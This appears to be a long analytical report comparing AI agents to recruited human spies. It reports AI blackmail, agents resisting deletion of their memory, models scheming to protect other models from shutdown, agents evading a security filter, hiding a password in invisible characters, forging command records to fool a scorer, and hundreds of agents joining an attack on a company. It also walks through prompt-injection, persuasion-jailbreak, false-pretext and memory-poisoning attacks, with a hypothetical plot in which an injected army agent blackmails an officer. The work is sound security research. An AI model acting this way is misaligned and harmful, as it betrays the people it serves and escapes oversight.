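Calling the model a disloyal insider means saying that it has aims that conflict with those of its principals and chooses threats to achieve them. The best support is the labelling experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers when only their stated consequences changed. In the UK test, the AI agent also changed its approach when Demir exposed the malware, as one would expect of someone still pursuing a goal. This view requires the model's aims to be stable enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, but it doesn't require the model to have feelings or a wish to survive.

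On the second view, the model is a faulty tool, and the blackmail is a harmful output that its design and training produce under certain conditions. An engineer might compare it to a car with failed brakes, which nobody would call disloyal. The strongest evidence for this view is how far Anthropic reduced the blackmail by changing the training data. The view also keeps responsibility with the people who chose the model, gave it the mailbox and let it send emails without approval. However, a model that writes to someone under a false name is adapting to that person, which faulty brakes don't do. A chess program also adapts to its opponent without having any loyalties, so the model may still be a tool, but people can't rely on its fault staying in one place after they block it there.

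Third, the model may be acting out a role it learned from stories about machines that resist being switched off. The best evidence is that an early version of Claude Opus 4 copied a deceptive AI from research transcripts. But the model is only partly like an actor, because an actor who threatens someone on stage knows that the other person is acting too and does not send the threat to a real executive.

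The three views lead to different expectations if researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Disloyal insider | Faulty tool | Actor following a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive's wife already knows about the affair | Drops the threat or looks for another secret | May send the same threat anyway | Sends it if the scene still resembles a blackmail story |
| The company blocks the threatening email | Looks for another way to apply pressure | Stops, or repeats the blocked step | Does whatever usually comes next in such a story |
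| The same facts appear in a dull dispute over a software licence | Still makes threats if as much is at stake | May change for no obvious reason | Makes far fewer threats |
| The shutdown no longer affects the model or its goal | Stops making threats | May continue | May continue if the story cues remain |

The first change would be especially informative because it makes the secret useless while leaving the story nearly intact. The last change resembles the version of the server-room scenario without a motive. The results of that version are evidence against the explanation that the behavior is a simple fault triggered by the available tools, at least for the models that the researchers charted.

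The views can also each be partly true. A model could learn a character from stories and pursue that character's goals quite consistently because of a mistake in training. The experiments with changed consequences show that "faulty tool" does not fully describe how these models behave. "Disloyal insider" is a better guide to what an AI agent might do with a secret, although it suggests a settled hostility that researchers have not found. The tool is the better comparison for deciding who should answer for the harm, since the organisation chose to use the agent.

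### A hypothetical case: an adversary uses an AI agent to coerce an officer

The following case is hypothetical, and no incident described so far combines all its parts. An army headquarters uses an AI agent to manage its officers' email and calendars. A foreign intelligence service wants the date of a troop movement. The date is stored only on a separate network that the AI agent can't reach, but a major on the planning staff knows it.

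1. The foreign service sends the headquarters an ordinary-looking document from a supplier. Hidden text in it tells the AI agent to find something embarrassing about an officer in the planning staff and use it to obtain the date.
2. The AI agent reads the document and treats the hidden text as an instruction. It has become a confused deputy.
3. It searches the mail and finds that the major has concealed a large gambling debt from her commander.
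4. It writes to her that the commander will learn about the debt unless she replies with the date.
5. She replies, and the AI agent forwards her answer to the supposed supplier.

The foreign service has now coerced the major with a secret it never knew, without having to choose her, study her or send anyone to meet her. The AI agent has authorised access, holds the leverage and delivers the threat, but may have no information about whom it is serving. In that respect it resembles a person recruited under a false flag. The major is also an insider, and by answering she gives the foreign service something the AI agent could not have taken by itself.

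The adversary needs the threat because the date is on that separate network. If it were in the mailbox, the adversary could use the hidden text to instruct the AI agent to send it, and a threat would only add the risk that the major reports it. An adversary who controls an AI agent needs to coerce a person only for what the agent can't reach or do, such as information that nobody has written down or an approval that requires a human signature.

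The major sees a message from her own headquarters' software. She could take it for a malfunction, a security exercise or a colleague's cruel joke. Even if she recognises the threat as real, she can't tell from the message whether a foreign service is involved. A demand for the date of a troop movement would suggest that one is, because a model trying to stay in operation has no obvious use for that information. But a demand to keep the AI agent running would not rule out a foreign service, which might want to preserve its access.

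Investigators who looked only at the major would find a debt and a disclosure, but no meetings, payments or foreign contacts. They might conclude that she had leaked the date for money. The supplier's document and the AI agent's records would be much more useful, as long as the headquarters had kept them and the agent could not alter them.

The plan could fail at any step. The AI agent might ignore the hidden text, find nothing useful or refuse to threaten anyone, and the major might go straight to her commander. If each of the five steps had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the plan would succeed about once in 32 attempts. Those odds are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. Even low odds would matter to a service that could send the same document to hundreds of headquarters, although each attempt would give someone a chance to find the hidden text.

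## Can an AI agent be threatened, bribed or talked round?

In the hypothetical army headquarters, the foreign service used hidden text to take control of the AI agent and threatened only the major. It could also have tried a threat, a reward or an appeal on the AI agent, much as an intelligence officer would with a person. Experiments show fairly clearly that appeals and social pressure can change what language models do. Threats are more complicated, because their effect depends on what the target values and believes.

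### What a threat against an AI agent would need

Anyone who can email an AI agent can make a demand. It is harder to find something the agent values and to convince the agent that refusing would put that thing at risk and complying would protect it.

What an AI agent protects may show what it values. In the 2025 blackmail tests, models acted to stop their replacement or to keep pursuing an assigned goal. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that leading models have also schemed and deceived to prevent the shutdown of other models. Threatening a second AI agent might therefore work somewhat like threatening a person's relative, though a model that protects another may still refuse to hand over a secret to save it.

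An adversary could not rely on these preferences for long. A developer can release a new version of a model that responds differently to the prospect of being replaced, as Anthropic did, whereas an official who values her marriage today will probably still value it next month.

An outsider who emails an AI agent usually can't switch it off, delete its files or retrain it. A bluff still works if the agent believes it, and models sometimes act on claimed consequences they can't check. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in the labelling experiment, where it couldn't confirm what it was told about how its answers would be used. That claim was part of its assigned task, though, and a model might give it less weight in a stranger's email.

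A model might also think a real threat was part of a simulation, if it reasoned as Mythos 5 did about the people it attacked. It might then ignore the threat, or give in because it thought the secret was simulated too.

### Threats and memory

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves it. Without a saved record, an adversary has to repeat a threat in each new session, whereas a human source blackmailed with compromising photographs remembers them even when nobody mentions them.

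An AI agent's lack of memory also helps the adversary. An official who turns down a foreign officer can recognise him next time and report him, but an agent without a record of earlier attempts can't tell that the same person has returned. If each threat had an independent 5% chance of working, an adversary who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The organisation's logs might contain all 20 attempts, but someone would have to check them.

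A threat to expose an AI agent would have little force, because the agent, unlike John Vassall, usually has no offence to hide, and the people who run it can often read its messages. The threat could have more force if the agent had already broken a rule and was trying to conceal the breach.

### Behaving as if coerced

Nozick's last condition concerns the target's reasons for complying, which nobody can observe directly in a model. An experimenter can still test how its behaviour depends on the threat, by sending the same demand in three versions:

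- with no mention of harm;
- with a harm that will follow only if the model refuses;
- with the same harm, which will follow whatever the model does.

If the second and third versions raise compliance equally, the alarming language probably caused the increase. If only the second raises it, the model is behaving as if coerced, because its choice depends on whether refusing leads to harm.

That result would not show that the model was afraid, or that anything could harm it the way exposure harms an official. A security officer may not need to settle these questions, since the file leaves the building either way. They would matter to someone asking whether the threat wronged the model, or whether fear excuses what it did.

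### Cialdini's principles tested on language models

Cialdini and researchers at the Wharton School have tested the six principles behind Burkett's RASCLS framework on language models, along with a seventh called unity, a feeling of shared identity.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Half of the requests used a principle of persuasion, and the other half were controls without one. Persuasion raised the model's compliance rate from 33% to 72%.

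*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were about making drugs, and they covered six substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. The study ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

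| Principle | Asked for an insult, 2025: control → persuasion | Asked about making a drug, 2026: control → persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

In 2026 each principle raised compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the principles, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each one.

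Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. The user first made a milder request, which the model granted, and then made the one it would normally resist. Kuo's requests to Bergersen grew in a similar way, but the mechanism may be different. A person who has agreed once may want to stay consistent, while a model may just be continuing the pattern of its earlier answer, which is still in the conversation. If so, the effect would disappear in a new conversation, and a handler could not build on it for years as Kuo might have hoped to.

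Appeals to unity, such as a family tie, could also be powerful. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that in imagined scenes, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests about a steroid when a stranger asked and 66% when "your sister" asked. The model may have learned from human writing that people help their relatives, or the family setting may have made the request look less suspicious.

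Reciprocity is the closest of the seven to a bribe, because the user does the model a favour before asking for something. It added only seven percentage points in 2026. Offering a payment that depends on the answer would be a different test. A model that can't spend money might still respond to the offer, since people in human writing often work harder when paid.

One of the scarcity prompts included a false sign that the system was about to shut down. This may look like a threat, but the shutdown did not depend on whether the model refused, so a rise in compliance with this prompt would be a response to urgency rather than coercion.

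The 2026 rates also don't measure how often these models give out dangerous instructions in general, because the researchers used a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. Persuasion can change the response most in such cases, and might have much less effect on requests that a model almost always refuses. All three models were also smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' products.

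The effect was smaller in 2026, at 16 points compared with about 39 the year before. Reasoning may have reduced it, and the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the team had also dropped the easier request for an insult, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much reasoning contributed. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

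### Two weeks of pressure on working AI agents

The Wharton models only answered questions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could send emails, run commands and save notes for later conversations. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, talking to them by email and on Discord, a group-chat service.

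The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it would happen. They tried some attacks several times before they succeeded, and did not record every failure. The AI agents were also early prototypes with few restrictions on their tools.

One case came close to emotional blackmail in the everyday sense. An AI agent called Ash had published a post that named six researchers without asking them. One of the six, Alex, complained of a violation of privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but Alex treated this and later offers as inadequate. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its saved notes, disclosed what it had removed, and agreed to leave the chat server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering when someone new addressed it.

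Alex pressured Ash by blaming it for something it had really done wrong. Shapira and colleagues think the pressure worked because models are trained to respond helpfully to distress. Ash had agreed to leave the server, but when Alex offered forgiveness if it deleted its entire memory file, it refused, saying that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". An adversary therefore could not assume that a target that gives way on one demand will give way on all of them.

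Ash's owner then told the agent that it owned the server and could remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash agreed at once to stay, whereas nobody at the British embassy could have freed Vassall from blackmail so easily.

### Obeying people who were not the owner

Other researchers succeeded with less pressure. The two Claude-based AI agents, Doug and Mira, carried out most of a non-owner's requests to list, move and create files. Another researcher blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, said that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave the sender and subject of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the contents of nine.

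A stranger asked Jarvis, an AI agent that managed its owner's mailbox, for a Social Security number contained in an email. Jarvis refused, but then forwarded the whole email, which included the number and the owner's bank details. The AI agents often refused requests that looked harmful but granted ordinary-looking ones that did the same damage.

The agents also refused some requests. When a researcher flattered one agent's technical skill and dared it to forge an email's sender, it declined, even after being told that this was only an exercise. Jarvis refused to change the bank account number in the stored email, although it had already disclosed that number to the same person. The Wharton studies found a strong commitment effect, but here the first concession did not lead to a second.

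Doug and Mira rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their real owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. An AI agent that receives a threat may have the same problem, because the adversary could control the channel the agent uses to check the threat.

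Shapira and colleagues showed that memory affected whether Ash detected an impersonator. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the existing channel, Ash noticed that the underlying account was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier exchange, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its saved notes and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

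A researcher called Negev gained longer-lasting control over Ash. Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. Negev could edit the document at any time, and Ash did not check who was changing it, so Negev could give Ash new rules without persuading it again. Ash later removed people from the server and tried to get other AI agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another AI agent without being asked. Of the cases in the study, this one is the most similar to a handler's continuing control over a source, and it did not involve a threat.

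### AI agents that put pressure on other AI agents

An adversary may be able to get a secret from an AI agent without talking to it, by influencing another agent that works with it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes experiments that show how this could happen. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built a fictional firm's computer network and gave AI agents routine office work there.

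In one experiment, a lead AI agent supervised another that worked as an analyst. A user wanted to know when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, but this information was in a restricted document. The analyst reported that it did not have access. The lead replied that the board was furious and ordered the analyst to use every vulnerability it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the firm's internal website, forged an administrator's login and retrieved the document.

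The Irish Examiner's *Exploit every vulnerability* points out that the lead had no evidence that the board was angry. But the lead did have instructions to be strict with its subordinates and not to accept refusals, and the analyst had instructions to carry out the lead's tasks fully. So the pressure came from the analyst's assigned supervisor, and the analyst was following its chain of command, much as an official might obey a minister's improper order. In the quoted messages, the lead claims authority and urgency but doesn't say what will happen to the analyst if it refuses, so this was not coercion.

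In another experiment, one AI agent wrote social media posts and a second reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post that included a password, claiming that management had approved it and that the firm would otherwise lose money. The reviewer objected that publishing a password was dangerous. The writing agent replied that such decisions were above their level, and the reviewer withdrew its objection. When a security filter blocked the post, the agents looked for ways round it, and in rare runs they hid the password in invisible characters.

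In most runs, the AI agents refused. Irregular had also told the reviewer to accept the author's posts without much criticism, which made it a weak check. The full report mentions "several instances" of one AI agent persuading another to do something malicious, while Irregular's shorter summary mentions one case. Neither gives a rate. The tests show that an AI agent can argue another out of a safety objection, but not how likely this is in an ordinary office.

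### How AI agents joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how most of them came to take part.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that involve breaking into software. Its authors estimate that about 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into in the way the instructions required. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and one of them left a message in a software store that they could all use. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

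The AI agents soon worked out how to generate the answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they began looking for information about the scorer. This led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from the company's servers, and another posted instructions that worked. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in.

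About 700 agents took part in all. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, although some may have helped only briefly. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research to be useful and because they tended to help AI agents they regarded as peers.

The first of these reasons resembles a reward. A stolen password or a way to pass its test may help an AI agent with its task, though it has no use for cash. The board offered these to anyone who contributed. An outside intelligence service could make the same offer to an AI agent that was struggling with its assigned work.

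Some AI agents on the board also acted as recruiters. An agent that coordinated much of the work assigned them to find participants with little of their computing budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin those participants' own tasks. In one message, a recruiter argued that the other agent had nothing left to lose because its chance of a good score was already gone, that its sacrifice could help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its commitment. The recruiter did not threaten to make the target worse off. It combined an appeal to the group with an appeal to consistency, two of the principles that had the largest effects in the 2026 Wharton study.

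It is unclear how much of this was persuasion. METR notes that the AI agents may have treated messages from their peers as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal OpenAI model, so the 90% figure may reflect how one model responds to a particular situation more than hundreds of separate decisions to join.

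*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report with readers' comments on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI agent that did not join in. It noticed the malicious datasets and called the activity malicious.

METR's account of motives has another weakness. The transcripts were so long that its three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran. The investigators warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and may have made their reasoning look better than it was.

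The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning AI agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. The Hugging Face case fits this only partly, because many of the participants were already trying to cheat before they found the board. The group gave them a target and the means to attack it.

OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton expects hostile actors to use such groups deliberately, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). They might not need to supply every agent. If AI agents already share information on an improvised board, an adversary could add its own agent as a recruiter, and the others would have no obvious way to tell that it worked for someone else.

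### A forbidden request and a betrayal

In the Wharton studies, the user asked for the forbidden answer, and a user is normally one of the model's principals. When it complied, the model broke its developer's rules to help that user. It had no employer's secrets to give away, and nobody asked it to work for a foreign service. The 51% compliance rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI agent would betray a ministry.

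*Agents of Chaos* comes closer, because its AI agents gave their owners' private information to strangers. Jarvis exposed its owner's bank details as fully as a disloyal agent would have, but it gave no sign of having changed sides. It seems to have treated the stranger as one more person to help, and would presumably have kept working for its owner afterwards.

A recruited source also has to keep the relationship secret. Ash was bad at keeping secrets. It promised to keep a researcher's fictional password secret, then revealed in a public channel that there was a secret. It disabled its own email program to try to protect the password, and the next day published a long post about the episode. The AI agents in the Hugging Face attack were better at concealment. METR found false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small tests, and the AI agents were trying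 to fool the automated scorer, not a human supervisor.

No outsider in these cases openly asked an AI agent to serve a foreign state against its own principal, for a reward or under threat. A model might refuse such an approach much more often than it refuses a request for a list of emails. Doug and Mira did what a stranger asked when the request looked routine and became suspicious when it didn't, so a foreign service has good reason not to say who it is.

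## Can an adversary recruit an AI agent through what it reads?

An adversary can use an AI agent without offering it anything or revealing who is asking. It can put an instruction in a document that the agent will open, lie to the agent about the purpose of a task, or plant false material in its memory or training data. Each method has a rough counterpart in espionage.

| What the adversary does | Closest human practice | Where the likeness fails |
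|---|---|---|
| Places an instruction in a document (prompt injection) | A forged order | A soldier obeys because he thinks his commander wrote the order; an AI agent may follow text that nobody has signed |
| Gives a false account of the task | False-flag recruitment | A human recruit usually knows that he has entered a new relationship; an AI agent may treat the work as an ordinary job |
| Plants a note in its memory, or documents in its training data | A source placed in an organisation years in advance | A placed source knows whom they serve and can decide when to act; a planted note only has an effect when something brings it up |

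With any of these methods, the AI agent can carry out the adversary's instruction in the middle of an assignment and then finish the assignment properly, without changing sides or having any information that someone else was involved.

### An order inside a captured document

Suppose an army's intelligence staff uses an AI agent on a closed network to summarise captured documents. The enemy suspects this and adds a paragraph to a fuel ledger, asking any automated system that reads it to end every summary with the sentence "The soup in our canteen is excellent."

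1. A patrol captures the ledger and a clerk scans it.
2. An analyst asks the AI agent to summarise the day's documents.
3. The software puts the standing instructions, the analyst's request and the text of the ledger into the model's context.
4. The model writes the summary. Its training favours the analyst's request but, as with the hidden line in the CV, can't guarantee that it ignores the enemy's paragraph.
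5. The model may leave the paragraph out, report that the ledger contains a note to automated readers, or end the summary with praise for the soup.

The model would help the analyst most by reporting the note, because that would reveal that the enemy expects machines to read its papers. If the model praises the soup, it has treated an instruction in the data as if it came from the user. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "attribution confusion".

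A soldier would be very unlikely to make this mistake. He might obey a forged order that came through his own headquarters, but not one he found in an enemy ledger.

The army's own staff carry the paragraph into the closed network, but the network still limits what the enemy can gain. This AI agent can't email anyone, so the enemy can't use it to steal files, only to change what the analyst reads. An instruction to leave out one fuel delivery would be much harder to notice than the sentence about soup.

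Civilian organisations already face a version of this problem. According to daily.dev, the security company TrendAI demonstrated at a conference that instructions inside identity documents such as passports could make the AI agents processing them leak customer records.

### Documents that mislead without giving an order

The enemy could also influence the summary without any instruction. Qu and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper that praises itself and so gets a better review from an AI agent. They express the standard that an AI agent should meet as an equation:

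J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's question, d is the document, J is the AI agent's decision, and d ⊕ δ is the document with added text δ that doesn't change the right answer. The agent should make the same decision with or without the added text.

If the analyst asks how reliable the ledger is, a sentence saying that the enemy's best officers trust it should not affect the answer. False fuel figures, however, change what the document implies, and a human analyst could easily draw the same wrong conclusion from them. Armies have long deceived each other this way, so a false figure in a summary is not enough to show that anyone manipulated the AI agent.

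A biased assessment may also leave no suspicious action in the records, because the AI agent opened the right file and wrote the summary the analyst requested.

### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a large public competition with AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers to test whether an adversary can manipulate an AI agent through what it reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an injection had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep the manipulation out of its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary.

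The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, so they don't measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Contestants could keep trying, and by the end they had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

The requirement to hide the manipulation lowered the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it well enough in only about half of those. But contestants could read the conversation before writing their injection and knew which action the AI agent had to take, advantages that a foreign service would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

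Forgery seems to help an adversary recruit an AI agent, though it isn't always necessary. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Versions of this text worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Other contestants promised rewards or threatened punishments such as shutdown, and 4.0% of these attempts succeeded. That is slightly above the overall rate, but the figure can't isolate the effect of threats, because the category also includes rewards and most attempts combined several techniques.

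Newer models resist injections better. Anthropic reported results from a follow-up test in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Gray Swan, AISI, CAISI and the developers had built the test from 28 new scenarios, with 1,130 injections selected because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 3.1% and 20.0% of cases. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant non-Anthropic model, with a 16.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts.

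Anthropic also used attackers that adapt to the model. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, the attackers succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Given 10 attempts at each of 129 web-browsing scenarios, they succeeded in 11, and in none when Anthropic's strongest filters were switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that last result, which depended on the filters as well as the model. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

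An AI agent that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another. Without filters, Claude Mythos 5 failed in 8 of the 40 coding scenarios but in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while an attacker with 200 attempts at a version that operated a computer screen had a 78.6% chance of success. An army that tested its AI agent on email would have to test it again before letting it read captured ledgers.

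Much of this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models released in the first half of 2026. It found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of work and for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no results.

### What repeated attempts add

An adversary that fails with one document can write another. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and no attempt affects the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

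1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeded independently at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.969¹⁵ of the time, or about 38%, but the measured figure was 20%. The formula also overestimates the success rate in other tests. The row for Opus 4.5 uses an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

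| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan follow-up | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan follow-up | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

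The last row shows most clearly how an average success rate can hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all of them in one scenario. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, and all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 failed.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study of automated attack tools, one of which produced 7,132 working injections against a small model. The researchers think many of these were the same few tricks reworded, such as telling the AI agent that it had already finished the user's task. A model that resists one of these tricks will probably resist reworded versions of it too.

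This helps the defender until the adversary finds an injection that works, and then it helps the adversary. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful injections on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although these models had resisted the great majority of attempts during the competition.

An adversary's chances against many targets also depend on whether the targets fail independently. If a document had an independent 0.2% chance of working at each of 1,000 headquarters, the adversary could expect two successes and would have about an 86% chance of at least one. But headquarters that use the same model with the same instructions are not independent. The document might well fail at all of them, or it might work at hundreds. The chance of a disaster can therefore be very different even when the expected number of successes is the same.

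### A false account of the task

An adversary can also tell an AI agent openly what to do and lie about why. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

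Claude would normally refuse such work, so the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked reasonable on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, including which data to take.

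Even with the false story, Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. The story stopped protecting the group once the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign and close the accounts.

TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026), a report on state-linked hacking in the first half of 2026, describes a similar case. An attacker ran Claude Code against an organisation in Thailand after falsely claiming that the operation was a penetration test, a break-in that the owner orders to find weaknesses. The agent scanned the internal network, tried several known exploits and collected passwords. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) attributes the operation to a pro-Chinese group, but TrendAI lists the attacker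 as unknown and "possibly Earth Lamia", a group that it discusses with other China-aligned hackers.

VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports a third such case. The security firm OpenAnalysis examined an attacker's logs and found that he repeatedly told the AI agents his work was an authorised security exercise. The lie is useful because real testers make the same requests in much the same language, and a model can't check with the target whether it has hired anyone.

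These operations resemble false-flag recruitment in that the deceiver lies about who will benefit, as Kuo did to Bergersen. But Bergersen was turned against his employer, whereas the attackers in these cases ran the AI agents themselves, so they were the users whose instructions the models were supposed to follow. The agents were more like a locksmith who opens a house for a burglar posing as its owner, and who helps with the crime without being a member of the household.

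The cases show that a false account can get a model to do work it would otherwise refuse. They don't show that a foreign service could recruit a ministry's own AI agent this way, because the agent would have to accept the false account from someone who isn't its principal. It is also unclear to what extent the model was deceived. The claim that the work was an authorised test may have given it a false belief about the situation, or may only have made the request resemble others it had been trained to accept.

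### Outsiders who used someone else's AI agent

The clearest reported case involves Bankr, an assistant that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command. According to Il Foglio, an attacker in May 2026 sent Bankr's wallet an NFT, a digital token, that activated extra permissions, and then took about $175,000. Il Foglio's translated article says the attacker "managed to extort" the money, but it describes no threat. The assistant acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf.

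*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reconstructs a second case, in which an attacker stole an AI agent from a software developer. The developer ran Claude on a rented server, mostly to design websites. The attacker compromised the server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it to his own machine two weeks later. Claude's logs recorded the break-in because the attacker had used Claude to carry it out.

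If the attacker used the developer's own copy, he turned an AI agent against its owner. But he also took control of the machine it ran on, which gave him far more power than someone who can only send the agent a document. The case also has no real human equivalent, because a foreign service can recruit a clerk but can't copy him, with his files and work history, and take the copy away while the original keeps working.

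In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the Chinese cloud company had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said that it would stop. Its response confirms the attempt, but not that any agent handed anything over. TrendAI notes that the Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese "military companies" earlier in the year, but that doesn't show that an intelligence service was involved.

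Attackers can also hide their instructions in a tool that the owner installs. AI agents built with OpenClaw can use "skills", add-ons that anyone can publish. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed more than 1,000 malicious skills on the public site ClawHub to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. An owner who installs one is like a ministry that hires a contractor without checking his references. Ordinary malware inside the skill may do some of the stealing, in which case the AI agent only gives it access.

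None of these cases shows a foreign intelligence service getting secrets from a government's own AI agent through a planted document. This is weak reassurance, because a successful injection may leave a normal-looking reply, and an organisation that did notice it could mistake it for a software error. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals, at least, were developing tools for such attacks.

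### Planted memory

A prompt injection can outlast the conversation if the adversary gets something into the AI agent's saved notes, as Negev did with the agent Ash in experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

According to *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an adversary might plant a rule, a false fact, a forged authorisation, or an instruction that applies only when a certain trigger appears. In a headquarters, a forged authorisation might be a note saying that a particular supplier is cleared to receive delivery schedules. The AI agent could act on the note weeks later, when an officer with no connection to the adversary asks it to answer the supplier's email.

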